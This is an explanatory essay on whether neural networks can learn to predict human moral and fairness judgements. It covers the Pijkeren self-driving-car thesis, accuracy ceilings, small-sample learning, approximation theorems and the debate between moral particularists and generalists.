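# Can neural networks learn to predict human moral and fairness judgements, and what would failure show?

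## The question and a first failed attempt

People can usually say whether an act is right or whether a division of goods is fair, but they often cannot state the rule behind their answer. Since at least the early 2010s, researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines could behave morally, have tried to train neural networks to predict those answers. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input, here a description of a situation, into a prediction. As early as 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed asking many people to judge many moral situations and looking for patterns in their answers. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, regard this procedure as the forerunner of their own system. Some networks have predicted people's judgements well but others have failed,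 and one proposed explanation for the failures is that human ethics is too complex for a program to learn from examples.

*A Car that Kills* (Pijkeren, 2017), a bachelor's thesis in artificial intelligence at Radboud University in the Netherlands, shows how that explanation arises. Pijkeren tried to predict how people evaluate crashes that a self-driving car cannot avoid. Even a car with perfect sensors will sometimes crash, and it may have to choose the lesser of two evils. Surveys can show which choice people prefer, but they cannot cover every traffic situation. Pijkeren therefore collected questionnaires about some moral dilemmas in traffic and trained a network on the answers, hoping it would predict how people would evaluate other situations, but it could not.

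Pijkeren gives two explanations for the failure. The likelier one, in Pijkeren's view, is that the network had only forty-two training instances. The other possible explanation is that the human ability to judge a situation morally is "really complex". The thesis abstract contains no accuracy score, so it is unclear how badly the network did. The abstract also doesn't describe the network or how Pijkeren tested it, or specify whether an "instance" was a traffic situation, a respondent or a single answer. Whichever it was, forty-two is very few. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) reports roughly forty million decisions in the Moral Machine dataset, which comes from an online game about the same kind of crash. A network with forty-two examples could easily fail even if people's evaluations followed a fairly simple pattern, so the result gives little support to the explanation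 from complexity.

The plan was reasonable, and others had argued for it. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that engineers' hand-written rules soon produce bad results. For example, a car absolutely forbidden to harm people could not brake hard, because hard braking can give its passengers whiplash. Goodall compared the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from examples had overtaken those using rules written by experts. Goodall proposed having people score possible actions in simulated and recorded crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash, and training a neural network on the scores. A few widely accepted rules would limit the network's choices. Goodall also warned that a network trained on too narrow a set of scenarios could learn morals that nobody intended.

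Two other bachelor's theses from Pijkeren's programme, with the same adviser, had covered parts of this plan a year earlier. *User evaluations of moral behavior in self-driving cars* (Zwerver, 2016) surveyed how fair people find various algorithms for these cars and looked for the factors behind their scores. *Creating artificial moral agents for surveillance robots that can identify care and harm* (van Erp, 2016) trained a network on survey judgements of care and harm and tested it on new moral problems.

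### Training, testing and baselines

Suppose a researcher describes each crash by three numbers: how many pedestrians are in the car's path, how many passengers would die if the car swerved into a wall, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally (1 for yes, 0 for no). A case with three pedestrians, one passenger and a legal crossing becomes the input (3, 1, 1). If eight of the ten people who read this case call swerving fair, the network is trained to output 0.8 for that input.

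The simplest network has one weight per input. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a sum *s*, and converts *s* to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training starts from arbitrary weights, say 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. These give a sum of 0.2 and a prediction of 0.55, which is 0.25 too low. Training then changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are 0.175, 0.225 and −0.275, and the prediction for the same case rises to 0.62.

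This correction also raises the weight on passengers, as if more deaths inside the car made swerving fairer. We can't tell from one case which feature influenced the ten people's answers. If we add a case with the same pedestrians but four passengers, where only two people in ten call swerving fair, the same procedure lowers the weight on passengers to almost zero, a bigger drop than for either of the other weights. After many passes over many cases, the weights settle at values that fit the answers as a whole. Larger networks work the same way but put layers of such units between input and output, so one feature can change the effect of another.

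A network with more weights than examples can often memorise every training answer without learning anything that applies to a new crash, so a good fit to the training cases proves little. Researchers therefore set some cases aside and use them only for testing. Accuracy on these held-out cases is the usual measure of generalisation, which means success on cases that were not in the training set, or that differ from it in kind.

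A 2013 paper by Guarini in the philosophy journal *Topoi* gives a small, real example. The network received short descriptions of cases phrase by phrase: Jack or Jill, kills or allows to die, then a motive or a consequence. Its target output was 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. It had over two hundred weights and was trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. Only four training cases involved killing someone to escape an imposed burden, all labelled impermissible, yet the network also classed all 33 test cases with that combination as impermissible. A few dozen examples can thus be enough under favourable conditions. The conditions here were very favourable, since the cases combined a small stock of phrases and Guarini set the labels, whereas a questionnaire collects answers from people who may disagree.

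A test score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple predictor that a network must beat before we can conclude that it has learned something about the cases. Suppose respondents call 30 of 40 held-out crashes unfair. A program that ignores its input and always answers "unfair" will be right 75% of the time, so a network that scores 72% has done worse than the baseline. If respondents had called only 20 of the crashes unfair, the same program would score 50%, and 72% would be a real improvement.

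### What the network should predict

"Predicting human judgement" can mean at least three things, which a dilemma from the Moral Machine can illustrate. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate people, puts the dilemma into words. (A language model is a large neural network that is trained on text and can answer questions in words.) The brakes of a self-driving car fail. If it stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a barrier, it kills its passengers: a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman.

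To predict what one particular person will choose, a model needs information about that person, such as earlier answers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) uses people's choices in the Moral Machine, where a typical session consists of 13 dilemmas. Starting from the norms of a respondent's group, its model infers from the respondent's own choices how much weight they give to different moral considerations.

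A model might instead predict the modal response, the answer that most people gave. This is the easiest target to score because each dilemma has one correct label, but the label is the same whether people split 95 to 5 or 52 to 48. It also doesn't show how sure people are. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which covers 135 dilemmas, found that the majority is usually more certain when the minority is smaller than about 30%, but that the minority can be more certain when the split is close to even.

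The remaining target is the spread of answers. In distributional prediction, a model predicts what share of people will choose each option. SimBench groups the answers of its 492,921 Moral Machine volunteers by country, so a model can try to predict the split in each country. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on data in which annotators disagree, has separate tasks for predicting the distribution of labels for an item and predicting which label a specific annotator chose.

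A model that succeeds on one target may fail on another. If 60 people in 100 choose to swerve, a model that predicts "swerve" gets the modal response right but is wrong about 40 individuals. Predicting "60%" also gets the spread right, but still doesn't identify the 40 who chose otherwise. A report that a network "cannot predict human judgement" is therefore incomplete unless it names the target. Pijkeren's abstract refers only to "the human evaluation" of a situation, which could mean the modal response, the spread or individual judgements.

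### Fairness and moral judgement in general

Pijkeren's title is about predicting fairness, but the abstract is more broadly about which moral decisions people prefer. Barrett's (2026) encyclopedia article *Morality* describes moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that treats fairness as one domain of moral judgement, alongside harm, loyalty, authority and purity. On this view, every fairness judgement is a moral judgement, but someone can condemn an act as cruel or disloyal without thinking it unfair.

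People judge the fairness of different things. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments* separates judgements about shares (whether each person got a fair part of the money or goods) from judgements about procedures (whether the decision-maker was objective and the people affected got a hearing). *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015), a review of research on justice in organisations, adds two more kinds: judgements about whether people are treated with respect, and about whether they are given candid, timely information. A rule for sharing such as "equal parts for all" has no obvious bearing on whether a hearing was fair, so a network that predicts one kind of judgement may have learned nothing about another.

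In a crash dilemma, someone will be harmed, and the respondent judges whether it is fair that this person bears the harm. Such judgements can differ from judgements about the total amount of harm. Goodall's example is a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A program that minimises injury will aim for the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Goodall argues that many people would call that unfair because it targets the rider who wore protection and spares the one who did not. Respondents could therefore answer differently depending on whether they are asked which outcome is better or which is fair, and a network trained on a mixture of the two kinds of answer would receive contradictory examples.

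The wording of the question also matters because people do not always do what they think is right. Goodall mentions a driver who pushes a nearby car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a network trained on recordings of drivers would learn that behaviour too. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates moral judgement from behaviour by asking language models, in separate questions, whether an observer should report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would.

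### Predicting a judgement and being right

A network could predict perfectly what people call fair even if those people were wrong about what is fair. Barrett distinguishes the normative sense of "morality", what actually is good or bad, from the descriptive sense, what people consider good or bad. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the original Delphi paper, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "People think abandoning babies is bad" reports a belief, while "abandoning babies is bad" makes a moral claim. Delphi is a language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. They published those judgements without necessarily endorsing them.

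Philosophers disagree about how far apart the two senses are. Some moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of opinion, hold that a whole community can be mistaken. Others hold that what is moral is whatever people agree on. If so, a network that perfectly predicted that agreement would also be a reliable guide to what is moral. But even on this second view, the network would have no agreement to predict in many dilemmas, because people disagree about them. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) asks what a machine should do if 70% of annotators consider an action right and 30% consider it wrong. The percentages alone do not determine the answer. The same paper notes that most Moral Machine respondents preferred a car to hit overweight people rather than athletes. A good predictor would have to reproduce this preference, but the paper argues that nobody should build it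 into a car.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that gives moral judgements cannot remain purely descriptive, because its output creates and reinforces norms. This is a serious point about what happens when people consult such a system, but a test score still measures agreement with the people who supplied the answers. That agreement does not show that a model has reasons for its answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Pijkeren's network was meant to match questionnaire answers, a more modest goal than either.

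Delphi shows that a network can match human judgements of at least some kinds: it agreed with crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out cases. Those cases were mostly short descriptions of everyday conduct, such as helping a friend spread fake news, and Delphi started from a language model that had already learned a great deal from text. So its success does not settle whether a network can predict judgements of fairness in a crash, and neither does Pijkeren's failure with forty-two instances. Can neural networks learn to predict human moral and fairness judgements on cases they have not seen? If a network fails, is the cause its training, the answers people gave, or something about human ethics that no amount of training would overcome?

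## How much of human judgement any model could predict

Disagreement among people is one limit on how well a model can predict their judgements. If people answer the same dilemma differently, a model given only the dilemma must be wrong about some of them, however well it is trained. The best score any model could reach is called the ceiling. A network that scores 70% is close to the best possible result if the ceiling is 72%, but far from it if the ceiling is 95%. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from people's answers alone, before training a model.

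### Yes/no choices

Suppose a share *p* of people would choose option A in a dilemma and the rest would choose B. A model that predicts the choice of a person picked at random will be right with probability *p* if it predicts A and 1 − *p* if it predicts B. If the model sees only the dilemma, its expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of these two probabilities, which it reaches by always predicting the majority's choice. On a dilemma that splits people 70/30, a model that always predicts A will be right 70% of the time, while one that matches the split by predicting A 70% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

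The ceiling is 95% for a dilemma that splits people 95/5, 70% for a 70/30 split and 55% for a 55/45 split. If a test has the same number of answers to each dilemma, the overall ceiling is the average, 73.3%. A model with that score is wrong more than a quarter of the time, but no other model with the same inputs could be expected to do better.

Statisticians call the unavoidable error, here 26.7%, the Bayes error. For yes/no answers, it is the average of the smaller share, min(*p*, 1 − *p*), over all cases. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it from the shares of people who give each answer, without needing a trained model or the cases themselves. They also treat a model error below the Bayes error as a warning that the developers may have tuned the model to the test cases.

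With few respondents per dilemma, this method makes the ceiling look too high. Suppose the population is evenly split, so the true ceiling is 50%, but only three people answer. All three will agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise they will split two to one, so the larger share will average 75%. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that the estimate is too high on average. They also show that adding respondents reduces the bias more slowly for cases close to an even split. Controversial dilemmas therefore need the most respondents.

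A ceiling also applies only to answers collected in the same way as the answers used to estimate it. In an image-recognition example from Ushio and colleagues, people who labelled shrunken photographs were less certain than the original labels implied, and the Bayes error estimated from their answers was higher than the error a good image model achieved. Similarly, a ceiling estimated from answers to "which outcome is better?" may be wrong for a network that predicts answers to "which outcome is fair?".

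Information about the respondent can raise the ceiling. Suppose the respondents to the 55/45 dilemma come from two groups of equal size, and 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second choose A. A model given each person's group can predict A for the first and B for the second. It will be right 85% of the time, compared with at most 55% for a model without such information.

If a model has to predict the most common response to each dilemma, it could score 100% even when people disagree, because each dilemma has one correct answer. But researchers have to estimate the majority from a sample. With nine respondents, the sample's majority matches the population's about 90% of the time for a 70/30 split, but only about 62% of the time for a 55/45 split. A model that knew the population's majority in every dilemma would still be marked wrong whenever the sample's majority differed.

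### Average ratings

Some studies ask people to rate how fair each case is, then test whether a model can predict the case's average rating. The usual score is the correlation between predictions and averages, which is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. An average over a few people depends partly on who happened to answer, so even a model that predicted the whole population's average for every case would score below 1.

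How far short depends on the reliability of the ratings, meaning the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate, equally large groups of raters who judge the same cases. If single raters have reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* raters:

reliability = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The highest correlation we can expect from a model is the square root of this reliability. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of computer models of meaning, uses both formulas and checks the result by splitting its eight raters into two groups of four and correlating the groups' average ratings. The two methods gave ceilings within 0.005 of each other.

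A single-rater reliability of 0.3 means that differences between the cases account for 30% of the variance in individual ratings, while differences between raters and passing influences such as mood account for 70%. Averaging over ten raters leaves the 30 unchanged and divides the 70 by ten, to 7. Differences between cases then account for 30/37 of the variance in the averaged ratings, or 0.81, the same as the formula's 3/3.7. The ceiling is the square root of 0.81, or about 0.90.

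| Raters per case | Reliability of the average | Ceiling on correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Cumlin (2026) derives the square root in *Rho-Perfect*. A perfect model predicts each case's true average, the one that an unlimited number of raters would produce. Let *T* be the variance of these true averages across cases and *V* the variance of the observed averages, which is larger because it includes noise. The correlation between true and observed averages is √(*T*/*V*). The correlation between two rounds of observed averages is *T*/*V*, which is lower because both rounds contain noise. A perfect model can therefore correlate better with the averages from ten raters (0.90) than a second group of ten would (0.81), so a model that matches the second group can still improve.

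Researchers can bring this ceiling as close to 1 as their budget allows by adding more raters. More raters do not raise the ceiling on predicting individual yes/no choices, because a more precise estimate of a 55/45 split does not make any one person's choice easier to guess.

Comparing a model's score with its ceiling helps show whether a failure comes from the model or from unreliable ratings. Cumlin examined a program that predicts how people rate the sound quality of recorded speech. Across all clips, its predictions had a correlation of 0.873 with the average ratings, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.392, but the ceiling also fell to 0.701, so the drop reflects both unreliable ratings and the program's weakness. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a clearer failure by a model that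 estimates how safe streets look to pedestrians. The reliability of single ratings was only 0.138, but averaging them raised the ceiling to 0.737. The model reached only 0.262, so unreliable ratings can't explain most of the shortfall.

The model can be unreliable too, because two copies of a network trained on the same data may give different predictions if they started from different weights. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which predicts how authentic people find images, measures this by training ten copies of each network and correlating their predictions. It estimates the ceiling for a single copy as the square root of the product of human reliability and model reliability. With a human reliability of 0.81 and a model reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.72, compared with 0.90 for a perfectly reliable model. When model reliability is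 this low, a researcher should train several copies before concluding anything about the people.

### Small training sets and small tests

A network trained on few examples may perform far below its ceiling. A linear rule, which predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, shows why a good fit to so few examples can mislead. Each training case gives one equation, in which the weighted sum must equal people's answer. With 42 inputs and 42 training cases, there are 42 equations for 42 unknown weights. If no case's inputs are a weighted sum of the other cases' inputs, exactly one set of weights fits all the answers, whatever they are. The rule would fit just as perfectly if we replaced every answer with the result of a coin toss, so its fit is no evidence of whether people's judgements follow a pattern.

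Forty-two inputs is an ordinary number for a traffic dilemma. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used that many to describe each dilemma from the Moral Machine, and its network had more than three thousand weights. If a network that size were trained on only a few dozen answers, it would fit coincidences in those answers as readily as real patterns. For example, if only two of the training dilemmas include a doctor, and the people who answered them happened to favour swerving, the network may treat the doctor as a reason to swerve.

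Held-out cases reveal overfitting only if there are enough of them. Suppose a researcher with 42 cases sets aside eight for testing. A model that is truly 75% accurate will get six right on average, but about 32% of the time it will get five or fewer. Flipping a coin would get six or more right about 14% of the time. A score of five out of eight could therefore come from either the 75% model or a coin. With 200 test cases, the 75% model would score between about 69% and 81% in 95% of tests. That is enough to distinguish it from a coin, but hardly enough to distinguish it from a model that is 70% accurate.

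Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The researcher divides the data into equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been tested. With 42 cases in six parts, the researcher trains six networks on 35 cases each and gets a test result for all 42. This makes the estimate of performance more reliable, but each network still has only 35 examples to learn from.

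Research on gambling choices offers a parallel to Pijkeren's result. In one competition, researchers had to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. The dataset had 90 choice problems, 30 of them reserved for testing. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, report that a wide range of common machine-learning methods failed when given only the gambles' raw payoffs and probabilities, while a psychological theory did much better. Suspecting a shortage of data, they generated about 100,000 artificial problems, labelled them with the theory's predictions, trained a network on these labels and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the small set of human choices. The network beat all earlier entries. The human choices had been predictable from the same inputs, and the earlier methods had lacked either enough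 examples or a good starting point.

### What universal approximation guarantees

Mathematical results on universal approximation count against the view that networks fail because human ethics is too intricate for any network to represent, however many examples it is given. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved that networks with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate practically any function from one list of numbers to another, as closely as we like, if they have enough of these units. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that this power comes from the layered structure and does not depend on a particular formula inside the units.

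So if the share of people who call a crash fair depends on the numbers that describe it, some network can compute that share almost exactly, however complicated the relationship. But the theorems assume that the inputs include everything that matters. If people care whether the driver was drunk and the description omits it, two crashes can have the same description but different verdicts. Any network will then give both crashes the same prediction, at best the average of the two verdicts.

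The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats as separate questions which functions a network can represent, whether training reaches a useful solution, and whether the result holds beyond the training sample. Universal approximation answers only the first. Infinitely many functions fit the same 42 training answers and differ everywhere else. Networks can approximate all of these functions, and the theorems give no reason to expect training to find the one that describes people.

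Later theorems quantify this gap between what exists and what a program can learn. Suppose we know only that networks approximate a function well, and we want to guarantee an error below ε for every possible input. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the number of examples any method needs can then grow like (1/ε)^*d*, where *d* is the number of input variables. Ignoring a constant factor, an error of 0.1 can require about a thousand examples with three input variables and 10^42 with forty-two.

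A single badly predicted case would break that guarantee. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) also considers average error. When there are many input variables, no method can guarantee a root mean squared error that shrinks much faster than one over the square root of the number of examples. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes roughly four times as many examples. Grohs and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the limited information in a finite sample, and that it remains even when networks can express the function very efficiently. Their proofs assume examples without noise, but questionnaire answers contain a lot of it.

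All these bounds describe the hardest functions in a very large class. Human judgements may be far simpler, in which case far fewer examples will be enough, as the 59 training cases were in Guarini's experiment. The theorems don't show how simple human judgements are, but they do prove that a network can fail for lack of examples even when another network of the same kind, with different weights, would succeed.

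### Learning curves

A learning curve, which plots test accuracy against the number of training examples, is the most direct way to find out whether a network has too few examples. A researcher might train networks on 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 dilemmas and test each on the same held-out dilemmas. They would repeat this at each size with different random selections of training dilemmas, because results from small samples vary a lot. Horizontal lines on the plot would mark the baseline and the ceiling.

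If the curve is still rising at its right-hand end, more data would probably help, and the failure so far is little evidence about human judgement. If it has levelled off near the ceiling, the network has learned almost all that its inputs allow. If it has levelled off well below the ceiling, more examples of the same kind would add little, and the researcher has to look at the inputs, the network's design and the way it was trained. Pijkeren's thesis reports one training set of forty-two instances, which gives a single point near the left end of such a curve and can't show whether the curve is still rising.

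In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared classic theories of choice with neural networks on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They varied the amount of training data, using up to about 9,000 pairs, and tested the models on about 1,000 others. With little data, simple theories did best, because a network free to learn any relationship between gambles and choices fitted the noise. With all the data, this unconstrained network was among the best models. It predicted the majority's preference in 84.8% of problems, compared with 81.4% for the best version of expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Agrawal and colleagues found the same reversal for traffic dilemmas.

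Even the ranking of the theories depended on the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern account of risky choice, predicted choices better than an older version of the theory on datasets the size of those in earlier experiments, but worse on larger ones. Peterson and colleagues also built a model that chooses between a few classic formulas depending on the gambles on offer. It predicted almost as well as the unconstrained network and needed fewer examples. Assumptions that are roughly right can replace a good deal of data, so a dataset large enough for one network may be too small for another.

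### Completeness

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, since each dataset has its own baseline and its own ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, put them on a common scale. The completeness of a model is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that the model achieves:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

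In the example with three dilemmas, random guessing gives an error of 50% and the lowest achievable error is 26.7%. A model that is right 68% of the time has an error of 32%, so it achieves 18 of the possible 23.3 percentage points of improvement over guessing. Its completeness is therefore 77%, which indicates much better performance than the 68% accuracy alone suggests.

Fudenberg and colleagues apply the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 Swiss students, who stated what guaranteed payment they would consider as good as each of 50 lotteries. The baseline, which predicts the lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, which accounts for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains, reduced this to 67.38. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts, for each lottery, the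 average of the training answers to that lottery. Its error was 65.58. The theory therefore achieved 36.43 of a possible 38.23 reduction in error, a completeness of 95%. Almost all of the remaining error arose because students gave different answers to the same lottery.

The best theory tested of how people invent "random" sequences of coin flips was only 24% complete. When completeness is this low, a better model could predict much more from the same inputs. When completeness is high but the error is still large, as with the lotteries, a more elaborate model will hardly help, and researchers need new inputs, such as information about the person answering. A moral-judgement network with a high error could be in either situation.

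A model's completeness is specific to a dataset and a set of inputs. For example, a model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one collection of games and 97% complete on another, where one action was clearly better against a random opponent. Using a lookup table as the benchmark requires many answers to every case. The table also predicts only new answers to old cases, so it can't show how well any model would do on a dilemma that nobody has judged before. Liang notes that researchers without enough repeated answers can instead use a flexible machine-learning method as the benchmark. But if that method also has too little data, its error will be higher than necessary, and the theories compared with it will look more complete than they are.

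A model can also score high on completeness because it is flexible. Fudenberg and colleagues could not tell whether prospect theory scored 95% because it describes people well or because its adjustable numbers let it imitate many different datasets. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which researchers estimate by fitting the model to artificial data and seeing how closely it can match them. The more kinds of artificial data a model can match, the less its fit to real answers reveals about the people who gave them.

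## Whether moral judgement has a pattern to learn

The approximation theorems leave open how simple human moral judgements are. Philosophers disagree about a closely related question, whether morality depends on principles, and their answers imply predictions about what a network could learn. Generalists think it does, and explain morality using principles such as "keep your promises" or "do whatever produces the most happiness". Particularists think it doesn't, and some of them deny that there are any true moral principles. Guarini, in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), calls this a second-order dispute. Two people can agree that a killing was wrong and still disagree about whether any principle made it wrong.

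### Features that change direction

Jonathan Dancy defends one of the best-known and most radical versions of particularism. It rests on holism about reasons, the view that a fact can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it, or not at all, in another. In an example from *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, returning something you borrowed is usually right, but it is wrong if you learn that the lender had stolen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark being funny, which can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way, depending on the context.

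The simplest kind of network, which gives each input one weight and sums the results, can't handle such features. Suppose *f* measures how funny a remark is, from 0 to 10, and *s* is 1 at a funeral and 0 at a party. A funnier remark is better at the party but worse at the funeral. Raising *f* always moves the network's sum in the same direction, so the network must get one of the two settings wrong. The formula *f* × (1 − 2*s*) gets both right, since it equals *f* at the party and −*f* at the funeral, and a layered network can approximate it.

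The formula is also a short rule with no exceptions, so a feature can change direction even where one rule covers every case. Generalists make the same point against Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reading of Kant on which the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principle that happened to fit every case would be a "cosmic accident". An accidental pattern would still be as useful for prediction as any other, though the accident may matter to a moral theorist.

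Holism therefore gives no reason to expect a layered network to fail, but a stronger particularist claim might. Berker's *Particular Reasons* describes particularists as holding that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all moral truths.

### McDowell on rules

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that nobody could turn an adult's moral outlook into a set of rules. However carefully people draft rules to express their own outlook, they will meet cases where applying the rules mechanically seems wrong. This can happen even if they haven't changed their minds, because the rules never fully captured what they thought.

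McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes respecting one person's right matters more than avoiding upset to someone else. A rule such as "avoid upsetting people" gives the wrong answer in such cases. To be reliably kind, a person must also be sensitive to fairness and, by the same reasoning, to anything else that can matter morally. McDowell thinks of this as a single sensitivity, similar to perception. If that is right, a network given only the size of each person's share will sometimes mispredict judgements of fairness.

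McDowell argues that using a moral word consistently doesn't prove that someone is following a rule, even one they can't state. He uses an example from Wittgenstein in which someone told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Every number up to 1000 fits the rule as we understand it, but a finite run of correct answers never proves that an inner mechanism guarantees the next one. Likewise, a network's fit to its training answers doesn't prove that it has such a mechanism.

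People nevertheless tend to apply moral terms to new cases in the same way. According to McDowell, as Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, this is because they share a "form of life", meaning common interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what. A network trained only on coded cases does not share this form of life.

### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start by observing that non-moral information alone can change our moral verdicts. For example, we hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and we decide it was right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgement.

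Their argument, which Tsu discusses in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply these words consistently to cases they have never met.
3. They can't have memorised the answers to new cases, so something must carry over from the old ones.
4. An act is right or wrong because of what it is like in non-moral respects, so what carries over must be a pattern in the non-moral features of acts.
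5. Without such a pattern, people could not have learned the words. They have learned them, so there is a pattern.

The argument targets the claim that morality is "shapeless", meaning that right acts share no non-moral feature that sets them apart from other acts. Tsu follows Jackson and his co-authors in taking particularists to be committed to this claim, although Dancy rejects that reading of his view.

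The pattern can be complicated. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no single feature in common. Chess may resemble tennis in one respect and tennis may resemble catch in another, while chess and catch share neither. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games could still share a disjunctive feature, that of having F1 or F2 or F3. Critics find this too easy, because the things in any collection share the feature of being on a list of its members. But a list of known games can't be used to classify a new one, whereas "F1 or F2 or F3" can. A lookup table differs in the same way from a network that succeeds on held-out cases.

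Step 4 relies partly on supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Most philosophers on both sides accept it. But supervenience could hold even if morality were an endless list of unrelated cases, each with its own verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that such a list would not count as a set of principles, because it would be hugely long, full of irrelevant detail and unable to explain anything.

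Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore argue for the stronger claim that right acts share a pattern in non-moral terms, because it would otherwise be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently. Ordinary moral argument also assumes that similar acts deserve similar verdicts. For example, people who oppose contraception because it is unnatural have to explain why they don't oppose spectacles.

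### Replies to the argument

Tsu defends the particularists with four replies. The simplest, from Jay Garfield, is that human minds could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case someone should have stated it by now. Nobody has done so even for games. But people learn many things they can't state, such as the rules that make a sentence ungrammatical. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, adds that language programs with no built-in grammar have learned much of the structure of language from examples, and suggests that similar general-purpose learning might pick up ethically relevant structure from human interaction. Garfield's reply is therefore a weak objection to the existence of a pattern, though it does show that the argument from learning gives us no reason to expect a short one.

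Dancy had already answered a version of the charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), which argues that people can learn moral concepts from examples even if the examples don't share the kind of similarity that only a generalist could accept. Part of Dancy's argument draws on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, in which people took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. This suggests that they had learned what a typical bird is like, rather than a feature that all birds share. If moral concepts work the same way, the common feature required in step 5 is unnecessary. A network could still learn these concepts, provided that a case's resemblance to the typical examples depends on features in the case's description.

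John Horty's work on default reasoning leads to a similar result. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety can fly, and we withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Competence with "bird" may consist of knowing such defaults and when they fail. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith can't adopt this account, because a feature with exceptions isn't common to all the cases. Tsu is right about common features, but a network can learn exceptions as well as defaults if it sees enough of them. It will have trouble if the exceptions are very rare or never run out.

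McDowell's reply casts the most doubt on a network's prospects. On his view, the acts that people call cruel or pious may have nothing in common in non-moral terms, and someone may need to share the outlook behind the word to see the pattern. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice what they have in common and still not understand why the word applies. The foreigner could presumably predict that the next dance will also count as filial piety, but might not recognise filial piety in a very different act, such as giving up a job to nurse a parent.

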